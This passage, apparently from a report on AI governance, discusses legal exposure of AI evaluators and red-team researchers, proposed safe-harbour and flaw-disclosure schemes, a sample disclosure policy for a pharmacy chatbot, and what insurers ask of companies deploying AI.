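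Evaluators could also face claims from people who relied on their conclusions. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a shopper sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* over slippery shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. An AI evaluator that reports only to its client is in a different position, but issuing a public "certified safe" badge would bring it closer to the magazine's. Stating the version tested, the methods used and the limits of the test therefore helps protect both the evaluator and the reader.

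Uninvited researchers have less protection. A company may suspend their accounts for breaking its terms of use, even if the prohibited requests were part of a safety test. They may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under that law, but companies can still sue. The policy may not cover research into biased or otherwise harmful answers rather than security flaws. In 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined to create a copyright exemption specifically for research into the trustworthiness of AI.

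Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers from losing their accounts. Because an attacker could pose as a researcher, universities or other independent bodies could approve applicants in advance. Researchers whose accounts were suspended could appeal.

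The technical protection could matter more in practice, because a suspension can quickly end a project without any lawsuit. Independent approval would also stop companies from admitting only friendly researchers. But both protections would be voluntary, and a developer's promise would not bind the police or other companies.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared system for sending reports to every affected company. Sharing reports is particularly useful because one attack can work on several models, though the system would have to control who sees dangerous details.

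The pharmacy could adopt much of this in a one-page policy. It could list the test accounts researchers may use, promise not to sue those who follow the rules, and commit to acknowledging reports within two working days. It could also allow publication after 90 days, a common period in software security, or sooner once the flaw is fixed. A report provides useful information but also creates legal risk, because the pharmacy can no longer say it didn't know about the flaw. Inviting reports and then not reading them could therefore be worse than having no programme.

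### What insurers ask for

Insurance can pay for some of these losses, but a company can't assume its ordinary policy covers AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The pharmacy should ask its insurer in writing whether a wrong dose from the chatbot would count as an excluded AI claim, a product claim or a professional error, because it may have a separate policy for each.

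Specialist insurers are more willing to cover AI if they can examine the system first. Munich Re assesses a model's performance before insuring against its errors. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI agents, bases its cover on a standard that includes regular adversarial testing by outsiders. Applicants should be ready to provide their test results and incident history, and to describe the limits on what the system may do and how humans oversee it.

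Insurers could offset the fear that testing will produce damaging evidence by charging less to cover well-tested systems. To do this, they would need to tell good tests from superficial ones, and they have little claims history to learn from. Ramakrishnan cites work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that draws on cybersecurity to argue that liability and insurance have a limited ability to make AI safe.

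Applicants also need to answer insurers' questions accurately. If the pharmacy says it has no known critical faults but its red team's report lists one, the insurer may refuse to pay or try to cancel the policy. Whoever completes the application should read the latest test report first.
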